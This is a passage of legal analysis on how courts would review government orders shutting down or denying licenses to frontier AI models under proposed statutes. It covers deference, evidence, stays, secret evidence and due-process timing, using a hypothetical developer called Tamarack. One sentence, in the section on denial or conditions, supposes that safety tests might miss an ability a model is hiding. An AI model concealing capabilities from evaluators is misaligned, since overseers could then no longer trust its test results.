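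That provision relies on courts already deferring and doesn't specify how much they should defer. Since *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, it probably secures only the respectful attention that any careful agency receives, so Commerce would gain little from the same wording in an AI law. Another part of Dodd-Frank does specify the degree of deference. When a federal bank regulator decides that national banking law overrides a state law, courts weigh the decision by its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency, which is close to what *Loper Bright* already allows.

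A stronger instruction would face a constitutional objection. Article III gives judicial power to the courts, and on one view this includes the power to decide what a statute means, so a judge who had to adopt a reading she thought wrong would not be exercising that power. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Klein*, the 1872 case about pardons, for refusing to let Congress dictate a result. Justice Thomas suggested in his *Loper Bright* concurrence that codifying *Chevron* might be unconstitutional, as the Cato Institute notes.

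Dorf on Law's *Could Congress Reinstate Chevron?* (2024) gives the main argument that Congress could restore judicial deference by statute. It is generally accepted that Congress can delegate discretion in one statute at a time, and it is hard to see why judges would violate their duty by respecting the same choice when Congress makes it for many statutes at once. The holding in *Loper Bright* also rests on the APA, which Congress can amend, although the majority discussed Article III at length.

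The reply works best for future statutes, where Congress can state in advance that an unclear term leaves a choice to the agency. It is weaker for existing ones, because the *Loper Bright* majority thought that a statute has a single best reading and that many ambiguities are accidents. Drafters of an AI law can avoid the argument by naming the terms they want the agency to define. A general power to make rules may not be enough. Public Citizen's *Does Loper Bright limit the CFPB's power?* points out that the provision giving the bureau power over debt collection contains no word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

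### The test results and the record behind them

*Loper Bright* did not reduce deference to agencies' factual findings. Miller (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, describes the decision as silent on this, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote in the opinion that section 706 requires deferential review of factfinding. Squitieri told a Senate committee that the decision did not purport to change how courts review facts or policy.

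Suppose Tamarack's engineers find that the test software accidentally revealed a password in five of the 12 successful attacks. If the agency reran those five tests without the password and got the same results, a judge would accept the figure of 12. If the agency never responded to Tamarack's objection, the judge would probably set aside the denial. The judge would not decide in either case which side's engineers were better at testing models.

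AI evaluations can be hard to defend because a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts the testers give it. An agency that expects a lawsuit should keep the exact model version, the full logs, the failed runs and a record of any disagreement among its own staff. If Tamarack's laboratory counted four successful attacks and an outside auditor counted nine, the agency may still rely on its own count of 12, but it must explain why when it makes its decision. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at that time and generally ignore reasons its lawyers think of later, even better ones.

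The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this problem. If the Secretary has published methods for measuring a risk, the Secretary must use them to prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, though not for a provisional one. But the section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment. That would be risky in court, since a judge is more likely to find an order arbitrary if the Secretary chose the test after seeing the model.

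### The forecast

The leading case on scientific predictions is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate how much a new reactor's fuel would harm the environment. It assumed that permanently buried waste would release nothing, even though nobody had built a permanent repository. The D.C. Circuit rejected the assumption because it kept a serious uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions.

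The Supreme Court reversed for three reasons. The commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and it had deliberately overestimated other releases in the same table. It was also making predictions in its own field, "at the frontiers of science". Justice O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing such predictions, as opposed to "simple findings of fact", "must generally be at its most deferential".

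The commission had earned some of that deference. Its record included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and about 1,200 pages of hearings. It had admitted that water might enter a repository after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, and its staff had estimated the odds of several of these events. A new AI office with a ten-page memorandum could quote the same sentence from O'Connor's opinion, but it would have a much weaker claim to deference.

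*Seven County* extended this deference in 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry oil out of northeastern Utah after writing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for not fully analyzing the extra drilling and refining the railroad might cause. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion required courts to accept an agency's choices about what to analyze if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

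Kavanaugh also dropped O'Connor's word "generally", writing that a court "must be" at its most deferential when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments, including judgments about what is "significant" or "feasible". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the decision's sweeping deference with the Court's hostility to agencies in *Loper Bright*. The two decisions are formally consistent, since *Loper Bright* concerns law and *Seven County* concerns discretion. But whether an effect is "significant" under a statute looks partly like a question of law, so lower courts will have trouble deciding which decision applies.

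Tamarack has a good argument for reading the two precedents narrowly. Both involved the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to study environmental harm but never forbids it from approving a project. Kavanaugh stressed this and contrasted the Act with laws that limit what an agency may finally decide. The AI licensing law is such a law, because it lets the agency deny a license on this ground only if the model would "probably" cross the line.

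The word "probably" lets Tamarack challenge the forecast without asking a judge to make a new one. Suppose the staff's best estimate was 40%, and it rose to 65% only because they used the most cautious assumption at every step. *Baltimore Gas* allows cautious assumptions in an environmental study. But a judge reviewing the licensing law afresh could hold that "probably" requires the agency's best estimate, and a 40% chance would not meet that standard. The company could also challenge the facts behind the forecast. If the current model completed only seven attacks, the agency would need to redo a projection that started from 12.

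Tamarack would probably lose if it only offered a rival forecast of 35% from equally good experts.

### Denial or conditions

The agency must also explain why it didn't choose a less severe option that it had obvious reason to consider. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), federal officials had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, but abandoned the whole rule after deciding that the belts would not work well. The Supreme Court held that they had acted arbitrarily because they never considered requiring airbags alone.

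Tamarack offered to train the new model on computers with no internet connection and to stop for tests every two weeks. The agency could reasonably reply that someone might steal the model, or that tests might miss an ability the model was hiding. A judge would accept either answer if the agency had given it in the denial and had some evidence for it. If the law said the agency "shall deny" a license above the limit, Tamarack could not use its offer to challenge the denial, because the agency would have had no discretion to justify.

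The FRONTIER Act allows an order to cover only some users, purposes or means of access. An order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the Secretary may issue the order even if such action is available. Tamarack could still argue that a full shutdown was arbitrary if blocking one feature would have removed the danger. Congress could strengthen that argument by requiring the Secretary to make a finding on alternatives. The procurement law in the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic case, for example, required the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available".

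### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In a formal hearing under the APA, the party seeking the order normally bears that burden, which in a licensing case is the applicant. Mark and Scher likewise describe approval regulation for AI as requiring companies to demonstrate safety before the government lets them proceed. The licensing law in Tamarack's example is more favorable to developers because the agency has to find a probable danger.

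The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary at a provisional-order hearing and requires "adequate evidence," but doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and have defined it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower bar than "more likely than not."

Suppose two credible tests indicate that Tamarack's model is dangerous and two equally credible tests indicate that it is safe. Whoever had the burden of proof would lose, whether Tamarack had to prove safety or the Secretary had to prove that danger was more likely than not. Under the "adequate evidence" rule, the Secretary would probably win, since two credible tests can support a reasonable belief that the model is dangerous. The bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be before issuing a final order.

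In court, the burden shifts to the challenger, who has to show that the agency's decision was unlawful. A judge would ask only whether the Secretary could reasonably have found the evidence adequate. Together, these two lenient tests give the government a large advantage, which is easier to justify for a 45-day order than for one the Secretary can keep renewing.

### National security and secret evidence

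Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess officials about security threats. In the 2025 TikTok case, the Supreme Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment about what China might do with Americans' data. Officials often have to act on incomplete intelligence, and judges have no good way to test predictions about a foreign government's plans.

This deference has limits. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a district judge in Washington to stop the Pentagon from treating it as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award its founder received from the Chinese government. The judge thought this probably fell short of substantial evidence, and the Pentagon soon dropped the designation. The two courts in Anthropic's cases disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's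 account of the risk.

The government may also show a judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers never see. The D.C. Circuit allowed this in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), after aviation officials revoked the licenses of two Saudi pilots they considered security risks. The pilots received the unclassified material and could respond in writing, and the judges read the classified evidence themselves.

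Due process ordinarily requires the government to tell a company what it has decided and why, show it the unclassified evidence (as in *Ralls*, the wind-farm case), and give it a real chance to answer. The government can postpone some of these steps in an emergency. In a 2011 terrorism-finance case, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury*, the Ninth Circuit went further and held that the Treasury Department should have tried to give an Oregon charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The charity's assets stayed frozen because the court thought the error had not changed the outcome.

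Suppose the government has an intelligence report that a foreign group has copied part of Tamarack's model. The government could tell Tamarack which server the group had entered without revealing its informant. If it withheld that detail, Tamarack could not show that the server held only an old, harmless version of the model, and a judge who read only the report would have no reason to ask which version was there.

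The FRONTIER Act's hearing rule has no exception for classified evidence. A developer could argue that Congress left one out deliberately, because another part of section 8 lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex. Government lawyers would reply that the president controls access to national secrets and that Congress would have been more explicit if it wanted a company to have them. Giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance would largely address both concerns.

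### Whether deference hides pretext

Critics of deference worry that officials can use technical forecasts to disguise political punishment. For example, a Secretary who dislikes Tamarack's chief executive could justify acting against the company by citing a staff estimate that its next model has a 65% chance of being dangerous. A judge who defers to that estimate may never learn why the Secretary asked for it.

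*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) supports this concern. The Supreme Court upheld limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries because they had a plausible security purpose, despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims. But a year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He found that the Commerce Secretary had enough evidence to add the question, but that his stated reason, enforcing voting-rights law, was contrived.

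Defenders of deference can argue that it protects only an agency's honest judgment. A developer can challenge that honesty by pointing to a competitor's similar model that the agency approved, or to a sudden change in testing methods. With a strong showing of bad faith, it can ask for internal documents. Judges deciding a free-speech claim also do not simply accept the agency's account of its motives. If courts reviewed every forecast afresh, judges with no technical training would have to choose between expert predictions, and the largest companies can hire the most persuasive experts.

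Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer's case would start in a court of appeals, so the developer would probably have to prove pretext from the department's own record. The census challengers sued in district court and could rely partly on documents outside the official record.

Congress could make pretext easier to detect without changing the standard of review. If the Secretary had to publish testing methods in advance and apply them to every developer's comparable models, Tamarack could compare its results with its competitors'. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to use any published methods before issuing a final order. Its sponsors would only need to require the Secretary to publish methods and give developers a way to see one another's scores.

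## Limits on stays and injunctions while the case is pending

A court may take months to decide whether to cancel a shutdown order. Until then, the order normally remains in force unless a court grants interim relief, which is a stay or injunction that lasts only while the case is pending. Congress can restrict interim relief without limiting the right to sue, and the FRONTIER Act does so both before and after a final order.

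### The two tests

The Supreme Court set the test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an asylum case. Courts consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of winning or of irreparable injury is not enough. When the government opposes the stay, its injury and the public interest merge into one factor.

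The test for a preliminary injunction is very similar. In the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's sonar training off southern California because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. Roberts required them to show that they were likely to win, that irreparable harm was likely, that the balance of hardships favored them and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which he thought too lenient. He ruled for the Navy without deciding who was right about the law, because the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the groups' interests.

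An injunction orders a party to do or not do something, while a stay suspends the legal force of the challenged order. Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, would ask the D.C. Circuit for a stay if it petitioned under the AI Kill Switch Act, or a district court for a preliminary injunction if it sued there to stop a penalty hearing. The difference seldom changes the result, but it can matter when a statute restricts one kind of relief by name.

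A company that loses only money usually can't show irreparable injury, because the other side can repay it if the company wins the case. But Tamarack could not recover its lost revenue from the government, and the D.C. Circuit accepted in April that such losses count as irreparable, though it refused Anthropic a stay. The argument over a shutdown order would therefore center on Tamarack's chance of winning and the danger to the public.

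Federal appellate rules ordinarily require a company to ask the agency for a stay before asking a court of appeals for one. The Kill Switch Act gives a developer only 48 hours to request reconsideration, so Tamarack should ask the agency for reconsideration and a stay in the same document.

### Refusals, renewals and withdrawals

A stay of a shutdown order lets the model run again, but a new applicant who was denied a license still has none if a court stays the denial. In the Supreme Court's *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1942), Justice Frankfurter explained that no court can grant a permission that the agency has refused, so a stay of the refusal "would in the nature of things stay nothing".

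A company that already has a license is better off because of section 558(c) of the APA. If it applies for renewal on time and the license covers "an activity of a continuing nature", the old license lasts until the agency makes a final decision. Suppose Tamarack's license to sell a model expires on December 31, and Tamarack applies for renewal in October, as the agency's rules require. If the agency still has not decided in March, Tamarack can keep selling. If the agency refuses in April, a court can probably keep the old license in effect during its review, using its power under section 705 to "preserve status or rights".

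Selling access to a model is clearly a continuing activity. A single training run is harder to classify because it has a planned end. An AI law could settle this by stating whether a run that has already begun may finish while the agency considers a license extension.

Section 558(c) also protects a license holder against sudden withdrawal. The agency must first describe the problem in writing and give the company a chance to fix it. It can skip both steps if the company acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that believed a model was about to cause a disaster would rely on the safety exception.

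Neither House bill licenses developers, so this protection would matter mainly to the outside auditors that the FRONTIER Act licenses. The House draft requires the government to revoke an auditor's license if new technology has made its methods obsolete. Because that auditor has done nothing willful, it would get written notice and a chance to update its methods, unless safety required faster action.

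### Four limits, from weakest to strongest

| Limit | Existing example | What a court can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic stay | 8 U.S.C. 1252(b)(3)(B), on deportation orders | Grant a stay under the ordinary test |
| Higher threshold | 8 U.S.C. 1252(f)(2), on deportation orders | Grant an injunction only on clear and convincing evidence that the law forbids the deportation |
| No relief against named orders | 12 U.S.C. 1818(i)(1), on bank regulators' orders | Act only through the exceptions and review route in the statute |
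| No relief until final judgment | 8 U.S.C. 1189(c)(4), on terrorist designations | Set the designation aside at the end of the case |

A clause that denies an automatic stay does very little to limit a judge's power to grant one. Before 1996, most immigrants who challenged a deportation order could remain in the country until the court ruled, unless the court decided otherwise. Congress reversed that default, but judges can still pause a deportation in a particular case.

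The terrorist-designation law goes much further. The secretary of state may designate a foreign group, which freezes its money and makes supporting it a crime. The group has 30 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* (2021), a pending case has no effect on the designation "unless the court issues a final order setting aside the designation". So even the court Congress chose to hear the case has no evident way to suspend the designation in the meantime. By contrast, the bank clause mostly keeps other courts from interfering, and the court of appeals that reviews a final banking order can suspend that order.

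The terrorism law is a poor model for ordinary regulation. Judge Randolph called it "unique, procedurally and substantively" in a 1999 opinion (reproduced by Refworld). The D.C. Circuit (2001) pointed out that groups had no chance to see or answer the evidence before being designated, and that the evidence could include press stories and other hearsay.

The FRONTIER Act sets a different limit at each stage. While a provisional order is in effect, it forbids relief except on certain constitutional claims, which would get the ordinary test. After a final order, it denies an automatic stay and sets a higher threshold by allowing the district court to stay the order "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful.

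The higher threshold may not apply on appeal, because the provision that sets it names only the district court. If Tamarack lost there, it could ask the D.C. Circuit for a stay under the ordinary test. The government would answer that another paragraph gives the district court exclusive power to stay an emergency order. Tamarack would also have to explain why it was likely to win on appeal after losing in the district court.

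### How judges read these limits

*Scripps-Howard* began when the Federal Communications Commission, without holding a hearing, let a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, raise its power and move to the frequency of a station in Cincinnati. The Cincinnati station expected interference and asked the court of appeals in Washington for a stay. The court had granted stays in such cases for years, but the commission now argued that the court had no authority to do so, because Congress had expressly allowed stays in one group of broadcasting cases and had not mentioned them in the group that included this one.

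Frankfurter refused to infer anything from that omission. He called the power to stay an order part of a court's "traditional equipment" and assumed that Congress would remove it only by saying so clearly. He found no pattern in other regulatory laws, since some made a stay automatic, some denied an automatic stay, some allowed a stay where necessary and some did not mention the subject. Only the wartime price-control law at issue in *Yakus* had removed the power. Justice Douglas dissented because he thought that Congress, by allowing stays in one section and not in the next, had made a distinction that judges should respect.

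The Kill Switch Act also does not mention stays by a court, though it provides that a request for reconsideration does not pause a shutdown order. The D.C. Circuit could grant a stay under the ordinary test because *Scripps-Howard* rejected Douglas's argument, though government lawyers could raise it again. The court could also issue an administrative stay, which would suspend an order for a day or two while it reads the papers.

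*Nken* shows that judges will read a restriction narrowly to preserve their power to grant stays when the text leaves them room. The immigration law barred courts from "enjoining" a deportation without clear and convincing evidence that it was illegal. Seven justices held that this clause did not cover stays. Chief Justice Roberts noted that Congress had used the word "stay" elsewhere in the same section. He added that courts grant stays because they need time to decide a case, but the government's reading would require a judge to decide the case before granting one. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, replied that a stay is a kind of injunction and that the majority had left the clause with almost no effect.

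A clearly worded statute can still remove a court's power to issue stays or injunctions while a case is pending. The Supreme Court's *Miller v. French* (2000) concerned an Indiana prison that had operated for years under a court order to improve its conditions. A 1996 law let prison officials ask a judge to end such an order. If the judge did not rule within 30 days, or 90 with good cause, the request would "operate as a stay" of the order until the judge ruled. The prisoners wanted the judge to block that automatic suspension.

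Justice O'Connor held that the judge could not block the suspension, because the word "shall" and the fixed start and end points left no discretion. The law also allowed an immediate appeal when a judge blocked the suspension but not when a judge refused to, which made sense only if blocking it was always a mistake. Seven justices agreed on that reading. Five of them also held that the law did not intrude on the courts' constitutional role, though they left open whether a much shorter time limit might.

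In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected another attempt to avoid a statutory limit on injunctions. Detained immigrants had won injunctions requiring bond hearings for whole classes of detainees. Immigration law bars lower courts from orders that "enjoin or restrain the operation of" certain provisions, except for an individual immigrant. The detainees argued that the injunctions only made officials follow the law and did not restrain its operation. Justice Alito wrote for six justices that people commonly speak of the "unlawful" operation of something, so the bar also covered orders against officials who were applying the law wrongly.

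A developer could not avoid a similar clause in an AI law by arguing that the agency had misread the statute. The justices did not decide whether the immigration clause also forbids a declaration, a ruling that states the law without ordering anyone to obey it. That question does not arise under the FRONTIER Act while a provisional order is in effect, because the Act also forbids courts to "review" such an order.

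These cases leave some doubt about the FRONTIER Act's threshold for final orders. The government would point out that the clause mentions stays explicitly, unlike the clause in *Nken*. Tamarack would reply that the same sentence sets the same condition for canceling an order as for staying it. A judge who had already found the order unlawful could cancel it, so the government's reading would make the power to grant a stay nearly useless. Tamarack could therefore argue that "determines" must include a preliminary view formed early in the case. The government's reading is more natural, but a judge who wanted to keep the traditional power could adopt Tamarack's. An administrative stay would be much harder to justify, since no judge can determine in an afternoon that an order is unlawful.

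### Who benefits, and what else can block an injunction

Three district judges blocked the president's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), Justice Barrett wrote for six justices that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but may not extend an injunction further just to protect others.

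*CASA* would matter little to a challenge to one shutdown order. If a court suspended the order against Tamarack, its customers could use the model again, and its cloud provider could run it. The decision matters more for general rules. If the Department of Homeland Security required every large developer to install a shutdown control that Tamarack considered unlawful, an injunction for Tamarack would leave its competitors bound by the rule. They could sue too, or bring a class action. They might benefit if Tamarack obtained a stay under section 705 of the APA, which postpones the rule itself, but *CASA* did not decide how the APA's remedies apply to people outside the case.

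An older law can also block an injunction that the review clause would allow. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 sharply limits federal injunctions in any case "involving or growing out of a labor dispute". Congress passed it because judges were using injunctions to break strikes. Employers have recently asked district courts to stop cases before the National Labor Relations Board, arguing that its officials are unconstitutionally protected from removal.

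In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld injunctions for SpaceX and two other employers, reasoning that a dispute about the board's structure is not a labor dispute. In December 2025 the Third Circuit disagreed in a nursing home's case, because the challenge had grown out of a labor case against the employer. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can end the conflict between the two courts.

*Axon* allowed structural constitutional claims to be brought in district court, but it did not guarantee an injunction. Even when no statute like the Norris-LaGuardia Act restricts injunctions, the challenger must show irreparable harm. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit refused an injunction to Leachco, a maker of infant cushions, because facing a hearing before officials with unlawful protection from removal was not by itself irreparable harm. A developer that relied on the FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional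 claims could therefore get an early hearing and still have to keep its model shut down.

### The argument from unequal harms

Supporters of strict limits argue that wrongly suspending an order could permit an irreversible catastrophe, while wrongly leaving it in force would make the developer lose revenue and perhaps its place in the market. They conclude that Congress should not let a judge risk a catastrophe on the basis of a few briefs.

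Judge Richard Posner wrote the usual balancing test as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, a 1986 contract case. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if P × H₁ is greater than (1 − P) × H₂. P is the challenger's chance of winning, H₁ is its harm if the judge wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the other side's harm if the judge wrongly grants the injunction.

Suppose Tamarack would lose $300 million during the case. The government estimates a 1% chance that the model would cause $50 billion in damage in that time, an expected harm of $500 million. If Tamarack has a 70% chance of winning, its side of the formula is $210 million (70% of $300 million) and the government's is $150 million (30% of $500 million), so Tamarack gets its injunction. If its chance of winning is 60%, the figures are $180 million and $200 million, so the court denies the injunction.

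The formula needs adjusting here because it counts the danger only if Tamarack loses, and a model can be dangerous even if the shutdown order is unlawful. If Tamarack claims that the Secretary skipped a required notice, its chance of winning is unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, so the judge should count the full $500 million, which is more than Tamarack's entire loss. If Tamarack claims that the government tested the wrong model, a strong case also makes the danger less likely. The argument from unequal harms is therefore much stronger against procedural claims than against claims that the model is safe.

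*Winter* gives the government some support. Roberts criticized the lower courts for dismissing the Navy's fears as speculative, since predictions about the effect of an injunction nearly always are. He deferred to senior officers who had explained in sworn statements why each restriction would spoil their training. But those officers were describing exercises the Navy had run for 40 years, while Commerce officials would be predicting the behavior of another organization's software. Roberts also thought it relevant that the sonar training was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. By the same reasoning, a court should worry more about a model released last week than about one that millions of people have used safely for a year.

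A shutdown can cost more than the argument assumes. The FRONTIER Act covers risks of more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer earning $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $2.5 billion during a 90-day order, more than the damage from an accident just above that minimum. Money is a poor measure of the deaths the bill also covers, and the victims would not be the people profiting from the model. Still, the case for refusing a stay is strongest when officials have evidence of a disaster well above the bill's minimum.

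Courts can also be wrong about which harms are reversible. In *Nken*, Roberts wrote that deportation is not always irreparable, relying on the government's statement that it helped people return if they won. In 2012 the government told the Court that this statement had not accurately described its practice. Tamarack could switch its model back on after winning, but by then its customers might have signed contracts elsewhere. Congress could reduce that loss by compensating developers for unlawful shutdowns, which would also strengthen the case for keeping orders in force during review.

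### Weak evidence and repeated renewals

The argument from unequal harms works poorly when the evidence is weak. If an official claims that a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. The official supplies both numbers, and can make up for almost any lack of proof by assuming a larger disaster. A judge who relied only on this calculation would rarely grant a stay.

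Judges can guard against this by asking for evidence of how probable the harm is before considering its size. Under *Nken* and *Winter*, a challenger who shows only a possible injury already cannot get a stay or injunction. Courts could likewise expect the government to show more than a possible harm, for example with a sworn statement from the people who ran the tests and an account of how the model could cause the harm. The government would not have to prove that a disaster was likely, and officials with a real emergency should be able to provide this evidence within days.

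Under the ordinary test, a judge could also reduce the risk with a partial stay, letting Tamarack serve hospitals and existing business customers while the feature that worried the government stayed off. The FRONTIER Act lets the district court "limit" a final order, but only after the court makes the same finding that the order is unlawful. A judge who thinks an order is probably too broad may have to choose between leaving all of it in force and ruling against the government early.

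Renewals weaken the government's argument over time. Suppose Commerce serves Tamarack with a provisional order on June 1 and a final order on July 16. The final order expires on October 14, and the Secretary can renew it until January 12 and again until April 12. If Tamarack sued on July 16 and the case took 200 days, the ruling would come on February 1. The model would have been off for 245 days, and the order Tamarack first challenged would have expired months earlier.

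The order's expiry would probably not end the case, because courts will decide a dispute that ends too soon to be fully litigated and is likely to happen again to the same party. But the bill treats each renewal as a new final order with a new finding. Tamarack would need to add each renewal to its lawsuit, and the Secretary could answer an objection to the July tests by relying on tests from January.

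The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, similarly stayed on the terrorism list after winning in court. The group was first listed in 1997. Until 2004, each designation lasted two years and the secretary of state could renew it. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2001, and again in 2010, that the group had not had a fair chance to answer the evidence. Both times the court left the designation in force while the State Department reconsidered. The department removed the group from the list in 2012, after the court set it a deadline.

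An official who acts within hours of a warning can be excused for having little evidence. By the first renewal under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had 135 days to test the model, and the developer's losses would have grown throughout. Congress could keep the higher threshold for the first final order and apply the ordinary stay test to every renewal. The Secretary could still keep a dangerous model off, but if the developer showed that it was likely to win its case, the Secretary would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real.

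## How long a developer can be made to wait: due process and free speech

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department keep a model switched off for up to 45 days before most claims could reach a judge. Due process lets the government postpone a hearing in an emergency, but courts expect it to follow reasonably soon. If the order also restricts speech, courts expect a judge to be involved much earlier.

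### Acting first and hearing the owner later

Judges use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the government owes. The test weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (and how much additional safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the Court ruled that officials could stop a man's disability payments without first holding a hearing.

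The precedent most favorable to the government is *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed federal officials to seize a product without first giving its distributor a hearing. In 1948 officials had concluded that the booklet sold with Nutrilite, a vitamin supplement, misled buyers about what the product could cure. They made eleven seizures in about four months, although nobody claimed that the product was harmful. Justice Douglas wrote that "where only property rights are concerned", it is enough for the owner to get a hearing and a court ruling "at some stage".

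*Ewing* helps Commerce less than that sentence suggests, because each seizure started a court case in which the distributor could have a full hearing. Justice Jackson still dissented, pointing to the trial court's finding that officials had brought so many cases to damage the business before any came to trial.

Coal mining is a closer comparison. A 1977 law requires the Interior Department to close a surface mine at once if an inspector finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger. Congress was thinking of the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a dam of mine waste collapsed in West Virginia and killed 124 people. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), mining companies pointed out that the department had overturned three closure orders against one company on appeal. The justices took this as a sign that the appeals worked, though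 they added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result. The trial judge had wanted the department to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours, but the justices accepted the five days allowed by the statute.

Mine owners had protections that the FRONTIER Act lacks. If the department refused temporary relief, the owner could challenge the refusal in court, perhaps within a week of the closure. The closure order also expired after 30 days unless the department held a public hearing at or near the mine.

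In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how soon the later hearing must come. A grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him without a hearing. The statute gave the agency 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. The Court weighed the harm the delay would cause him, the agency's reasons for it and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. It held that a 90-day wait for a decision would not always be too long.

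*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) had the opposite result. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test found a stimulant in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but not the procedure that followed, because state law set no date for a hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to rule. The trainer could easily have served the full suspension before officials decided whether it was justified.

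### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

Suppose Commerce serves Tamarack with a provisional order on day 0. If every official used all the time allowed, the U.S. House draft would produce this timetable.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for Tamarack to request a hearing |
| 11 | Earliest day for a final order if Tamarack has not requested one |
| 14 | Commerce must answer a request, made on day 0, to lift the order |
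| 40 | Commerce must decide the hearing if Tamarack asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | The court must set a schedule if Tamarack sued on day 45 |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses |
| 315 | The second renewal lapses |

Tamarack can influence these dates by choosing when to ask for a hearing. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. If Tamarack asks on day 0, Commerce must decide by day 30, and the order ends by day 37. If Tamarack waits until day 10, Commerce has until day 40 to decide. The seven days could then run to day 47, so the order ends by day 45 instead.

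Tamarack might get into court sooner by skipping the hearing, because Commerce could then issue a final order on day 11, which would allow an ordinary lawsuit. But Commerce would have no duty to act that early and could still keep Tamarack out of court until day 45. Tamarack would also lose its right to see the department's evidence at the hearing.

### Would 45 days survive?

A court would probably uphold the 45-day period in general. It is half as long as the period in *Mallen*, and the dangers the bill covers are worse than those posed by a dishonest banker. The developer also gets an agency hearing. A judge asked to strike down the whole scheme would consider whether Commerce could ever apply it fairly, and it easily could if a model were helping somebody build a biological weapon.

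Individual orders would be harder to defend. In *Mallen* the justices gave great weight to the grand jury, an independent body that had already found probable cause to believe the banker had committed a crime. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can order a model shut down without the agreement of anyone outside the government. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a licensed auditor to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours if it decides that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that followed such a referral, unlike one based only on a staff memorandum, would have an outside judgment behind it, even though Commerce licenses the auditors.

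The timing of the hearing could also be a problem. Even if Tamarack asks for one immediately, it may spend 30 of a possible 37 days waiting for the answer. That resembles the racing trainer's complaint, although the bill sets deadlines and New York had not.

Commerce's legal position would be weakest if it let a provisional order lapse. The Court in *Ewing* assumed that a court would rule at some stage, but section 8(k)(1) would leave Tamarack with no court to hear its ordinary claims. Tamarack could instead seek compensation, which the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes property for public use. Tamarack would then be accepting that the order was lawful, so a court might not treat the claim as a forbidden request to review the order. Such claims would rarely succeed. In 2002, the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

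The urgency must also be real, as Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California insisted in Anthropic's case. If officials had known about a flaw in Tamarack's model for three months and still skipped the notice that section 8(e) normally requires, Tamarack would have a good argument that they owed it a hearing first.

Tamarack would probably have to wait for a final order before challenging how officials handled its own case, because the exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to section 8 itself.

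### When the order ends before the lawsuit does

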